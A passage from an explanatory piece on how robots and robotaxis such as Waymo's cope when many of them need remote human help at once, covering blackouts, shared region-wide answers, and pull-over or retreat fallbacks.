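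Few companies will employ enough people every day to handle the worst day, so it matters how fast they can take robots off the street. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge in requests. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals. That should speed up its response, but the company has published no measurements from a later power cut.

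When many robots ask the same question, one answer may be enough. Waymo can now mark a whole region as having a blackout, so the cars there have the context they lacked and send fewer requests. In the example with twenty robots, one shared answer would take two minutes, while answering each robot separately would take 40. The drawback is that a wrong entry on the shared map can mislead every robot in the district, whereas a wrong answer to one delivery robot misdirects only that robot. A shared answer also covers only the event it was made for. In November 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, and several robotaxis got stuck and held up traffic. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service there again.

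The remaining remedy is to let the robot do something sensible without an answer. It is usually better for it to retreat to a place where waiting does no harm, as the arm does when it returns the pan of oil to the hob, than to go ahead once it has waited too long. Going ahead can seem justified under the earlier cost rule, since a wait of 40 minutes instead of two would raise the highest risk of failure the robot accepts when picking up the glass jug from 3% to 41%. But robots would then take their biggest risks when many of them were in an unfamiliar situation and nobody had time to help.

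Self-driving companies have made pulling over their standard fallback. Several told the office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles do this if they can't reach a remote agent in time, and Waymo had its fleet pull over and park during a power cut before calling the cars back in waves. Markey's office objects that this assumes a vehicle can get off the road without the help it was asking for. A car boxed in by other stationary cars can't. A robot therefore has to retreat while it still has room to move, and should do so earlier when the operator is busy. If the queue for help is already ten minutes long, a delivery robot that expects to need help with a crossing should wait at the kerb.
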